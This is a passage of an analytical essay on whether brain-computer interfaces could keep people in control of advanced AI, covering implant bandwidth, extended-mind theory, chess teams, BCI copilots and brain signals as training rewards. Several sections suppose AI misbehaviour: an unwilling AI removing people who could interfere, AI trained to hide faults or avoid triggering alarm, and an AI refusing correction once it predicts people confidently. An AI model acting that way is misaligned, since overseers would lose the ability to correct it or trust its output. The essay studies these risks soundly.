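AI systems, by contrast, are improving on a timescale of months. A common measure is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the systems can complete with a given reliability. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that this length doubles every 4.2 months, and Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

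| | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI can complete | about 4 months | about 500-fold |
| Electrodes per implant, on Neuralink's schedule | about 9 months | about 16-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, long-term trend | 7.4 years | about 1.3-fold |
| Speed of the fastest speech implants, 2023–2026 | no clear growth | |

The table compares different kinds of measures, so it can't show exactly how much faster AI is improving than implants. An AI system that completes tasks 500 times longer isn't 500 times harder to oversee. The number of neurons a device records doesn't measure how much it can communicate, and one good idea could make a device much more useful without any new electrodes. The task-length data also come mostly from software work with clear measures of success, and the trend may not last.

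The user's own information rate is the most relevant measure for the argument, and by that measure Musk's prediction of a megabit per second by about 2029 looks very unlikely. Reaching it from 6 bits per second takes more than 17 doublings. To get there by August 2029, implants would have to double their users' speed every two months from now on, twice as fast as AI task lengths are doubling. If speed doubled every two years, which is still faster than it has grown since 2023, users would pass the speed of ordinary conversation in about 2029 and reach a megabit per second in the early 2060s.

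How much this matters depends on when people will need the connection. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is a high bar, because the survey counts only AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. On that timescale, engineers would have more than two decades to improve implants and test them on volunteers, and Neuralink could miss its schedule by ten years without much harm to the argument. Musk can't rely on that timescale, though, because he now expects people to have lost control within about ten years. People who expect powerful AI sooner have more reason to want a connection, but it is less likely to be ready by then.

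### Whether AI could speed up neurotechnology

Someone who accepts all of this can still argue that AI will help build the implants. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine, including neuroscience, into 5 to 10. A tenfold acceleration would cut the 7.4-year doubling time to about nine months, the same pace as Neuralink's schedule.

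Decoding already offers some support for this. Researchers test decoders on shared recordings, so they can measure improvements in software separately from improvements in electrodes. One set of recordings comes from the woman who reached 62 words a minute in 2023. The original decoder got about 24 per cent of her words wrong. By early 2026 another system had reduced this to 10.2 per cent, according to the review of speech implants, and *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) reports 6.2 per cent. These systems all used the same recordings, so the improvement came entirely from better AI.

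But this also shows that the acceleration has a limit. Better software recovered more of what she had tried to say, but it could not change how fast she had tried to say it. As error rates approach zero, better decoding can improve the results less.

AI could still help design better electrodes or discover how the brain represents facts, which might transform the input side. New designs would then have to go through trials, which involve a lot of waiting. To find out whether an electrode still works after five years, someone has to leave it in a brain for five years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts how it will age. Suppose a new implant needs three years of design and six years of trials. Even if AI cut the design time to zero, the implant would still take six years. Regulators might accept shorter trials if they thought the danger from AI was great enough, but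 people would then be having brain surgery while knowing less about the risks.

The order of events is also a problem if brain–computer interfaces are meant to keep people in control of AI. The acceleration Amodei describes begins only once AI systems are at least as capable as the best human scientists. People would then depend on those systems to design the interfaces, and would have to oversee that work with the eyes, hands and voices they have now.

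## Whether a person joined to an AI would still be in control

Even if an implant could carry information between a person and an AI system as fast as anyone wanted, the person might still have no say in what the two do together. The fourth premise is that she would stay in control. How plausible that is depends on what "merging" means, because people use the word for very different arrangements.

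The AI may be just a faster tool, as Grok was for the man with ALS who gave it tasks through his implant. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger niplav on the forum LessWrong, argues that most proposals for merging amount to this. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything someone with an implant can, only more slowly.

A closer connection might make the AI part of the person's mind, like her memory. Or the AI might do the thinking while the person is merely attached to it, which is close to Musk's hope that people could "go along for the ride".

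One test of control is what happens when the person and the AI disagree. If the AI is a tool, she can overrule it or stop using it. If it is part of her mind, the disagreement is within her, as when she is undecided about buying a house. If she is merely attached to it, the AI carries on despite her objection. Only the last case is clearly a loss of control, but other people, and perhaps the person herself, could find it hard to distinguish from an AI that has become part of her mind.

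### A notebook that counts as memory

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes in a notebook everything he needs to know. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and goes there. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and goes too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers say Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

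They don't think that every notebook would count. Otto's does because:

- he always has it with him, and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant
- he can get at the information easily
- he automatically accepts what it says
- he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did

They were unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

None of these conditions is about the brain. An AI on a phone could meet the first two about as well as an implant could, so the theory gives people little reason to have surgery.

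The third condition is a problem for oversight, because a reviewer who automatically accepts what an AI tells her has stopped checking it. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment came close to meeting this condition, and nobody would say they were in control. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it himself, which is what the fourth condition requires. But an AI system produces conclusions that its user has never seen or accepted before.

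People also trust their own memories without checking them and remain in control of themselves, but memory mostly deserves that trust. Whether an AI counts as part of someone's mind depends on how she treats it, not on whether its behavior justifies that treatment, so an AI that misled her could still meet the first three conditions perfectly.

### Musk's third layer

Musk's best argument that the person would stay in control is a comparison with the brain, which he describes as having two layers. The limbic system, a group of structures deep in the brain, produces drives and emotions such as hunger and fear. The cortex, the folded outer layer, plans and reasons. An AI would be a third layer on top, and Musk says phones and computers already are one, though the connection to them is slow.

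Musk says the cortex spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, even though the cortex is far more intelligent. Hunger, for example, gets people to read recipes and book tables, which it can't do itself. If he is right, a simple part of every human brain already directs a much more intelligent part without following its reasoning. An AI layer might serve the whole person in the same way. It would pursue what the person wants, and her slow thinking wouldn't matter.

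niplav calls the comparison "leaky", because the limbic system is not best understood as a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. An optimiser here is a system that searches for whatever actions best achieve some goal. In Musk's version the AI takes the place of the cortex, so the objection also has to work the other way round, and it does. The cortex may be cleverer than the limbic system, but it isn't a separate agent with a goal of its own.

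The cortex and the deeper parts of the brain grew from the same genes and will die with the same body. Signals of reward and emotion from those deeper parts strongly affect what the cortex learns. Neuroscientists have also largely given up the idea that evolution added the cortex on top of an older, finished brain, since the two developed together. By contrast, a company trains its AI separately from the user, partly for its own purposes, and the AI will still be running after the user dies. The comparison shows that a clever part can serve a simpler one when the two have been built as a unit, but it gives no reason to expect this from two things joined later.

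Even within one brain, the cortex serves the limbic system imperfectly. Contraception, for example, lets people satisfy the sex drive while preventing reproduction, which the drive evolved to promote. An AI that served a person's feelings in this way might keep her content without doing what she wanted. The limbic system also doesn't usefully oversee the cortex, because it can't tell whether a plan is good. At best, then, the comparison is a reason to expect that the AI would look after people, which is less than being in control of it.

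The comparison also assumes that the AI is already willing to serve. If it is, people don't need to join themselves to it to stay safe, and niplav remarks that using an interface to align an already aligned AI is trivial. An unwilling AI would have a reason to remove the influence of anyone who could interfere with its goals. This last point assumes an AI that pursues a goal as far as it can, and it is unclear how well that describes present or future systems.

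In a more promising intermediate case, the AI is mostly aligned but drifts, and a person has to keep correcting it. A faster connection would help her do that, but niplav replies that it would help only by a constant factor. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, they lose the gain as soon as the AI becomes twice as capable. This seems right, although a temporary gain could still be worth having at a critical time. After writing the essay, niplav put the value of such research about 1.5 times higher than before, but still thought other work was more promising.

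### Ten choices against a million

Hugo de Garis, a former AI researcher who expects a war over whether to build godlike machines, argues that merging is pointless. Computers could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part of a combined mind would hardly matter, and the result would be much the same as a machine with no person in it. In VICE's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he gives the example of a grain of sand in which every atom stores one bit and switches a trillion times a second. He says the grain would compute vastly more than a human brain, and that a baby with one added to its brain would no longer be human.

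A real grain that did this would give off billions of watts of heat, even at the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit, and would destroy itself. But his argument requires only a machine much faster than a brain, and a data centre would be enough.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, favours merging but reached a similar conclusion. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended a direct connection between brains and computers, "so that artificial brains contribute to human intelligence rather than opposing it". Kurzweil (2001), in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, supported the idea but thought it would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of extra decades. This doesn't trouble him, because he regards machine intelligence that grows out of human civilisation as still human. Calling it human may be reasonable, but that doesn't establish whether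 the person with the implant decides anything.

Suppose the person makes 10 choices a second, each between two options, which matches Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second. If the machine part makes a million choices a second, it makes 100,000 for each one she makes, and her share of the total is about 0.001 per cent. If the machine became ten times faster, her share would fall to 0.0001 per cent.

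Counting how many choices a person and an AI each make is a poor way to measure control. A car's engine computer adjusts the fuel and spark timing many times a second, while the driver may turn the wheel a few times a minute. The driver still decides where the car goes. Her choices matter more because changing one of them changes the destination, which is usually not true of the computer's adjustments.

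This suggests a good reply to de Garis, which is that a few choices are enough if they set the goals. Ten bits can specify one of 1,024 goals, and in an hour the person could supply 36,000 bits, or about 7,200 words of English at one bit per character. The original US Constitution has only about 4,500 words, and it has governed millions of decisions for more than two centuries.

But the Constitution doesn't do this by itself. Officials mostly accept it, courts decide what its words mean, and voters can remove people who ignore it. The person with the implant would need something similar, which the machine's speed makes difficult. Suppose the machine serves her goals in 99.999 per cent of its choices. At a million choices a second, it still makes ten bad ones every second. Correcting them would take every choice she can make, even if she could identify them instantly. She could manage if the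 bad choices were mostly trivial, or if she could correct thousands of them with one instruction, so the number of choices matters less than whether she can see the serious errors.

The AI could also influence the person's goals. If it considers 1,000 plans and shows her eight, she can choose freely among those eight, but only after it has rejected the other 992. Even without bad intentions, a shortlist based on what she liked last time would gradually narrow her options, until she was setting the goals only in a formal sense.

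A preprint by Kitamura (2025), *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, turns a related thought into a simple model. It assumes that a person truly consents to something only if her own brain does the processing that decides the matter. In slightly simplified notation:

C = g(B, F) ≤ g(B, B)

C is how much of this processing the person can do in a given time, B is the capacity of her brain, and F is the flow of information between brain and machine. C rises with both B and F. But F can't exceed B, because the brain has to handle everything that passes through the connection. The upper limit on C depends only on the brain, so a bigger machine doesn't raise it.

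The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, so the model describes the problem but isn't evidence for it. The model also limits how much someone can consent to per hour but doesn't account for how important each decision is, so the reply about goals still applies. Kitamura would raise the limit by attaching brain organoids, which are brain tissue grown from stem cells. The model counts this tissue as part of the user's brain, but that needs an argument, since it isn't obvious why new neurons would share her goals if a new computer might not.

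### What happened to chess teams

Chess is the longest-running test of what people add to a machine that plays better than they do. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The following year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had won their ordinary rapid match 4–0 a month earlier, but with computers calculating for both players, he lost his advantage and the match ended 3–3.

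In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. They finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines had counted for more than the strength of the players or the computers. The amateurs were skilled at getting the programs to examine the right positions and at deciding which program to rely on when their analyses differed.

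People still cite this tournament as evidence that a person with a machine beats a machine alone. That was true in 2005, and teams were still doing well in such events in 2014, but chess programs have improved enormously since then. Correspondence chess allows computers and gives players days to think about each move, and the great majority of games in its recent world championship finals have been draws. We would expect this if the moves come mostly from programs of similar strength and people add little to them.

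This doesn't prove that people add nothing, because perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so a small human improvement might never change a result. Large tournaments that set teams against unaided programs also seem to have died out, which leaves little direct evidence. But the pattern agrees with the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which people made the result worse on average when the AI was better at the task. On this record, people added something for perhaps ten to twenty years after Deep Blue, roughly the "couple of decades" Kurzweil had in mind.

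A chess player loses very little by deferring to a chess program, because the program is built to win, which is also her goal, and the rules define winning exactly. She also keeps some real control, since she can choose the opening, offer a draw or stop playing. When an AI agent runs part of a company, there is no such agreed goal, so a person who always defers to it may be giving up something she cares about. Yet the pressure to defer would be the same, because a company that often overrules its AI may lose customers, just as a player who often overrules the program loses games. niplav points out that once an AI is better than people at most of a task, the human part of a team becomes its bottleneck, and systems without a human part may outcompete the team.

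### A cursor with a copilot

An AI can also share control of a single movement with a person, instead of taking turns as chess programs do. Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested this in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). UCLA's engineering school, UCLA Samueli, reports in *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) that one of the four participants was paralysed from the waist down. All four wore EEG caps, which don't require surgery.

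*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the system works. The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or kept still. A decoder turned these four states into cursor movements left, right, up and down. The copilot, a separate neural network, followed the cursor and estimated how likely he was to be heading for each target. It then drew the cursor towards the more likely ones, as if they carried an electric charge.

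Participants had to move the cursor to one of eight small targets and hold it there for half a second. The copilot didn't significantly change how long they took to first touch the target, but the median time they then needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. The three participants without paralysis hit about 2.3 times as many targets per minute as before, and the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many. The published version gives a slightly lower figure for him, which Scimex's press release, *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, describes as almost four times.

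The participant still controlled which target was selected. The experimenters assigned the target and the copilot had to guess it from the movements, so it could succeed only if the participant steered towards the right one. With the copilot, all participants had a median success rate of 100 per cent. The copilot provided much of the precision, but the three bits of information needed to identify the target came from the participant.

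In another task, participants steered a robotic arm to one of four blocks and then to one of four crosses. When the arm came within an inch of a block, the copilot picked it up, and within an inch of a cross, it put the block down. Without the copilot, participants had to hold the arm still over the right spot. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* lists the successful trials:

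| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man succeeded in ten of 32 trials. An arm that carried a random block to a random cross would succeed one time in 16, or about twice in 32 trials, so he was steering the arm, though not very reliably.

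He did better in a longer task, which involved moving four blocks in a set order to crosses scattered over the table. Over seven attempts, 93 per cent of the blocks ended up in the right place, and the median attempt took about six and a half minutes. UCLA Samueli says that he couldn't complete the arm task without AI. That claim seems to be based on the one-block task, because the supplement gives results for the longer one only with the copilot.

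He probably did better in the longer task partly because he could pick up a misplaced block and try again. In the one-block task, a trial ended as soon as he put a block down anywhere, or after 40 seconds of movement. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this suggests that someone with weak and noisy control can still get what he wants if he can see an error and undo it.

The copilot made some of the mistakes. On the participant's early attempts, it used a more complicated rule that took into account the direction he was moving. Twice the arm failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. The same software closed the gripper on the wrong block and on the blocks that were delivered successfully. If we attribute the wrong block to the copilot and the successful deliveries to him, as seems natural, we are judging by whether the result matched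 what he wanted. Deciding whose action it was then requires knowing his intention, which the experimenters knew because they had given it to him.

Ordinary movement is similar. Someone who reaches for a cup doesn't consciously direct each finger, but we still say she picked it up. The neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, thinks the AI helps without taking control from the user. He also warns that the study had only one patient and that the tasks don't resemble daily life. The patient may also be atypical, because the researchers briefly tested two other people with paraplegia and stopped because their attempted leg movements produced too weak a signal.

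Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, is more worried. If an arm reaches its target mainly because the AI took over the movement, the user's score rises, but it becomes unclear how much of the action was his. She is mostly concerned about systems that keep adapting to their users. These may learn to maximise something easy to measure, such as how quickly the user accepts their suggestions, and drift away from what he wants in the long run. She proposes that researchers keep the decoded brain signals the same and vary only the amount of help, to find the point at which scores keep rising while users override the system more often or stop regarding the result as their own. Her paper reports no such experiment, but the copilot's designers could run one quite easily.

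Users' preferences give some support to this worry. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* reports that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct brain control, but that users preferred more control. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

The copilot study is good evidence that a person can stay in charge while a machine does much of the work. This was possible because there were only eight targets, the man could see where the cursor was going, and in the longer arm task he could undo a mistake. An AI agent rewriting a program could reasonably do far more than eight things, and its user may not notice for weeks that it guessed wrong. To give her the same kind of control the man had, someone would have to make the agent's guesses as visible and as easy to reverse as the copilot's, which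 a better decoder wouldn't do.

### Whether the person survives

All of this assumes that the person who agrees to the merger still exists afterwards. The American philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that a close enough merger could amount to suicide, with something else living on in the person's place.

Schneider's argument depends on what makes someone the same person over time. If a person is a living brain, then replacing more and more of it with chips will at some point end that person's life. Many people who want to merge with machines believe a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could run on other hardware. Schneider replies that a drastic enhancement changes this pattern, and nobody can say how much change is too much. Having the right pattern also can't be enough, because a computer could run two copies of someone at once, and they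 couldn't both be that person. Nobody knows whether chips could support consciousness, either. Schneider doesn't claim to know which theory of the person is correct, and she thinks this uncertainty is a reason for caution.

The argument is strongest against replacing parts of the brain or copying it into a computer. It is weaker against an implant that only adds a connection to an intact brain, as Neuralink's devices do. But an added part could still change the pattern if the person came to rely on it for most of her thinking. Kitamura's model assigns no identity risk to machine additions, but only because it defines that risk by the amount of added brain tissue.

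The usual reply is that people survive enormous changes if the changes are gradual. A woman of fifty shares few of her beliefs and habits with the child she was at five, and nobody thinks the child died. The British philosopher Derek Parfit went further, arguing that people should care about whether someone in the future is connected to them by memory, intention and character, rather than about survival in the strict sense. These connections come in degrees, so it may not matter that nobody can say exactly where one person ends and another begins.

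Parfit's view makes Schneider's argument less frightening, but it doesn't help much with control, because a gradual change can still take the combined being far from what the person wanted. Suppose the connection altered 1 per cent of a person's remaining original values each month. She would hardly notice a month's change, but after five years a little over half of her original values would be left, and after twenty years about 9 per cent. People's values also shift in ordinary life, but with an implant, a company might be responsible for much of the shift through its software updates, even if nobody intended it.

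A person joined to an AI could decide every month whether to stay connected, but the changes the connection had already made to her would influence that decision. She could guard against this by writing down, before connecting, which changes she would refuse, and by giving a friend the power to disconnect her. The friend would need to stay unconnected and judge her by watching and talking to her.

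## What brain interfaces might contribute without a merger

Brain recordings might help people build safer AI even if nobody merges with it. In a 2021 LessWrong post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, the philosopher Robert Long divided the possible uses of brain–computer interfaces into three groups. Enhancement would make people more intelligent. A merger would join them to AI systems, as Musk proposes. An "alignment aid" would record people's brain activity and use it to train AI systems better.

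Enhancement and alignment aids depend on fewer of the six premises than a merger does. Someone who supplies training data doesn't have to keep up with an AI or share decisions with it. Long also points out that an alignment aid only has to read brain activity, and that existing devices worn outside the skull might be good enough, in which case the slow progress of implants would matter less.

### How AI systems learn from ratings

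Developers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, so they have it learn from people's judgments. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a language model, people typically read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

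If both answers have the same score, the reward model predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model learns what people approved of, including any mistakes they missed. A choice between two answers also carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which sentences were good or bad. Most people never give a rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1 to 3 per cent for the share of users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

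Brain data might fill some of these gaps. When people notice a mistake, whether their own or a machine's, their brains automatically produce a characteristic electrical response within a fraction of a second. EEG can detect this response, called an error-related potential.

### A rating with an error signal attached

Suppose the engineer asks an AI whether she can safely delete an old function from a program. It says yes and gives its reasons in 20 sentences. She clicks thumbs-up, and the developers record a reward of 1. If she were wearing an EEG headset, they could add a second signal:

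1. An eye tracker notes when she reads each sentence.
2. The headset records her brain activity in the second that follows.
3. A decoder estimates the probability p that she noticed an error.
4. The developers combine this estimate with her rating.

For the last step they could borrow a formula from Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, who used it to train a robot arm:

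total reward = ordinary reward + α(0.5 − p)

The weight α determines how much the brain signal counts. If α is 0.3 and the decoder gives a 90 per cent probability that one sentence struck her as wrong, the reward falls from 1 to 0.88. The AI still learns that she liked the answer, and also that she would probably have liked it more without that sentence.

The decoder will often be wrong, though. Suppose it classifies each sentence correctly two thirds of the time, and only one of the 20 really bothered her. It has a two in three chance of flagging that sentence, but it will also flag about six of the other 19, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

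Averaging helps if many people read the same answer. With 100 readers, the decoder would flag the bad sentence about 67 times and each of the others about 33 times. Noise is therefore a smaller problem for training an AI than for helping one reviewer as she works. But averaging removes only random errors. If the decoder responds to something other than mistakes, it will do so for all 100 readers.

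### Training a robot arm

Kim and colleagues tested their formula on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object past obstacles. The ordinary reward depended only on success and collisions. The brain signals came from public EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes.

| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 2.5 |
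| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

The best weight raised the success rate from 22 to 37 per cent, but results at that weight varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also picked the best weight by comparing these same results, which tends to make it look better than it is.

None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. A program played back old recordings of their brain signals while the arm practised, and Kim and colleagues don't explain how they matched the recordings to the arm's movements. If the program chose a recording of an error whenever the arm made one, it must already have had a way to detect errors. Otherwise, the brain signals contained no information about the arm. The experiment may show that a learning system can tolerate a noisy reward of this kind,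 but it doesn't show that people's reactions taught the arm anything.

*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis by the first of these researchers, reports a larger effect from the same recordings. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39 per cent of the time with brain signals and never without them, compared with 54 per cent with a reward that experts had designed by hand. A weight of 0.7 worked best in the thesis, whereas performance in the paper was already declining at 0.4. The two experiments used different formulas and training times, so these results don't contradict each other, but developers would have to find the right weight again for each task.

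### Redrawing pictures

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ten participants wore EEG caps, looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder predicted their answers from the two seconds of brain activity before each press, and was right 80.7 per cent of the time. The researchers left out images that a participant rated differently on a second look, so this figure doesn't cover images people were unsure about.

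They then used the decoder to correct the AI. If it classified someone as unsatisfied, a language model compared the image with the request and rewrote the request, and the image generator made a new image. The share of images that satisfied people rose from 65 to 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 3 to 28 per cent for an older system, Stable Diffusion XL.

The main comparison is between the first and last images, so much of the gain could come from having several attempts, with a language model pointing out the faults each time. The brain signal determined only whether to try again, not what to change. The system also didn't learn from these corrections, so the next user would start with the same image generator.

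EEG is harder to decode during conversation than when people look at pictures. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which two people watched a cursor jump towards or away from a target. About two thirds of the time, a decoder could tell from their EEG which way the cursor had jumped. When the researchers applied the decoder to a spoken conversation with an AI, its output fluctuated continuously, and they decided not to analyse it statistically. Five of the six researchers work for a company called Auryal, so they had little reason to understate how well the decoder worked.

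Some researchers use near-infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) reports that these signals are related to how well an AI agent is doing, and presents the finding as a first step towards using the signals to train agents.

None of these experiments made an AI system safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might help, found no clear demonstration that training on brain data had made one safer either. It mentions that one attempt to train language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions had no effect, possibly because there was too little data. Training speech models on scans of people listening to stories did improve the models' performance on some language tasks.

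### A headset, a button or a mouse

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who suggested most of the ideas in Long's post, asked how much meaningful data a person with a brain–computer interface would produce in 30 minutes, compared with a person typing. The results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough answer for one kind of signal. If people are equally likely to be satisfied or unsatisfied, pressing a button gives one bit. A decoder that is right 80.7 per cent of the time gives:

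1 + 0.807 log₂ 0.807 + 0.193 log₂ 0.193 ≈ 0.29 bits

Each trial took about 28 seconds, so half an hour would produce about 19 bits from the headset and 64 from the button. Someone typing 40 words a minute would produce about 6,000 bits in the same time. The experiment wasn't designed to extract as much information as possible, and a good decoder might detect far more than satisfaction, but the button is still better for anyone who can press one.

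The case for brain data is stronger when people rarely rate an AI's answers. If they rate 2 per cent of answers, their ratings supply an average of 0.02 bits per answer. A headset that gave 0.29 bits for every answer would supply about 14 times as much, if people were willing to wear one whenever they used an AI.

A computer mouse might provide some of that more cheaply. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read answers from language models, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A reward model given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred in 55 per cent of cases, hardly better than guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64 per cent, and the mouse contributed more than the gaze. By the same calculation, 64 per cent accuracy corresponds to about 0.06 bits per comparison.

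The true figure may be lower, because Chang and colleagues used all their data to choose the most informative measurements before testing the predictions. It also isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figure, because the workers' preferences were much harder to predict than a clear reaction to a picture. But Chang and colleagues went further by using the predicted preferences to train eight language models, and quality improved nearly three times as much as with predictions from text alone.

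Long leaves open whether brain data would be better than asking people to rate answers from 1 to 10. One reader replied that the brain might separately reveal a dozen reactions, such as amusement, disgust and excitement, which people would struggle to rate all at once. The reader also noted that the relevant brain regions lie too deep for a headset to reach easily, and that facial expressions or sweating might be easier to measure.

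Another difficulty is how to train the decoder. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to predict which button people would press, so they counted it as wrong whenever it disagreed with the button press. But the hope was to learn something that people don't report. To train a decoder for that, researchers need some source other than a person's own rating to tell them what she really thought.

### Reactions people would not stand by

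People often have reactions they reject on reflection. A patient may flinch at an accurate diagnosis, and a reader may feel irritated by a good argument against her own view. People can set such reactions aside before they press a button to answer, but a headset records them anyway.

Mihić Zidar and colleagues' conversation task shows how easily this could go wrong. The AI completed sentences with more or less expected words to produce different levels of agreement. "She chopped onions before adding them to the soup" counted as high agreement, and "While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold" as low. The second sentence is surprising, but nothing else is wrong with it. A decoder that worked perfectly on this task would detect surprise, and an AI trained to avoid that signal would learn to tell people what they expect to hear. This would be particularly bad for oversight, because a reviewer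 most needs an AI to tell her things she doesn't expect.

If the headset signal suggests that a sentence bothered the engineer, developers could have the software highlight it and prompt her to say whether anything is wrong. She might notice a fault she had skimmed over, or say that she was only surprised. Her considered answer would then go into the training data instead of her first reaction. But with the decoder from the earlier example, nine in ten of these prompts would be pointless, which could cause approval fatigue.

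More data can also make some AI designs less safe. One proposal for keeping AI correctable is to make it uncertain about what people want, so that it treats correction as useful information. Another reader of Long's post pointed out that such an AI stops accepting correction once it can predict the person accurately, because the correction gives it no new information. That would be harmless if the predictions were right, but dangerous if brain data made the AI confident about reactions that the person would reject.

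### Knowing what people want and wanting it too

Some people who work on alignment object that this solves the wrong problem. They think an advanced AI will understand human values, and that the difficulty is getting it to act on them. A fraudster who understood better what his victims want would only defraud them more effectively. Today's language models can already describe in detail what most people would approve of, so a lack of information about human values doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

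This objection is strong against using brain data to teach an AI about human values. niplav adds that values may not be stored in any particular place in the brain, and doubts that the brain separates what people ultimately want from what they want as a means to it. The objection is weaker against using brain data as a reward, because a reward changes what an AI tends to do and not only what it knows. If people approve of answers that contain hidden faults, they train the AI to hide faults, and a brain signal that revealed some of those faults would make hiding them less rewarding. But the AI could also learn to produce answers that cause no alarm even when they should.

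Brain data would matter for safety only if it helped more than other uses of the same money. To test this, researchers could train one AI on ordinary ratings, a second on ratings plus brain signals, and a third on more careful ratings that cost as much as the headsets. Independent experts could then take plenty of time to look for faults in the answers of all three. The brain data would have proved useful if the second AI made fewer serious mistakes than the third, especially mistakes that the original raters had missed.

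### More capable researchers

Cognitive enhancement would help indirectly. If the people who work on AI safety could think better, they might find solutions that nobody can find now. Better thinking would also help with the comprehension problems that a faster connection doesn't address. An engineer who could keep more of a program in mind at once might understand one that would otherwise be too complex for her.

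niplav lists several ways an interface might help researchers. Looking up facts during a conversation would be faster communication, and a phone already does most of it. Holding 11 items in mind instead of 7 would be better thinking. Sending someone else a complete mental model, instead of explaining it, would be a bit of both, but nobody knows how to record such a model or write it into another brain.

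A device could also improve someone's thinking indirectly. Erler and Müller mention a possible interface that alerts people when they get distracted. That would suit reviewers like Anthropic's testers, whose attention failed after many routine requests. A company called BrainCo has sold EEG headbands for monitoring pupils' attention, and some Chinese schools have tried them. But other researchers question how reliable these measurements are, and even an accurate reading may not show whether someone is concentrating on the work or on a phone.

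Evidence that stimulation improves healthy people's thinking is mixed. In 2015 Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled studies in which healthy adults received a single session of weak direct current through the scalp, and found no reliable effect on thinking. Other researchers disputed their methods. Repeated sessions have produced more encouraging results, at least for older people. In 2022 Shrey Grover, Robert Reinhart and colleagues reported on an experiment in which 150 people aged 65 to 88 had 20 minutes of stimulation on each of four consecutive days. Participants remembered word lists better when they received alternating current of the right frequency in the right place, and the benefit lasted at least a month.

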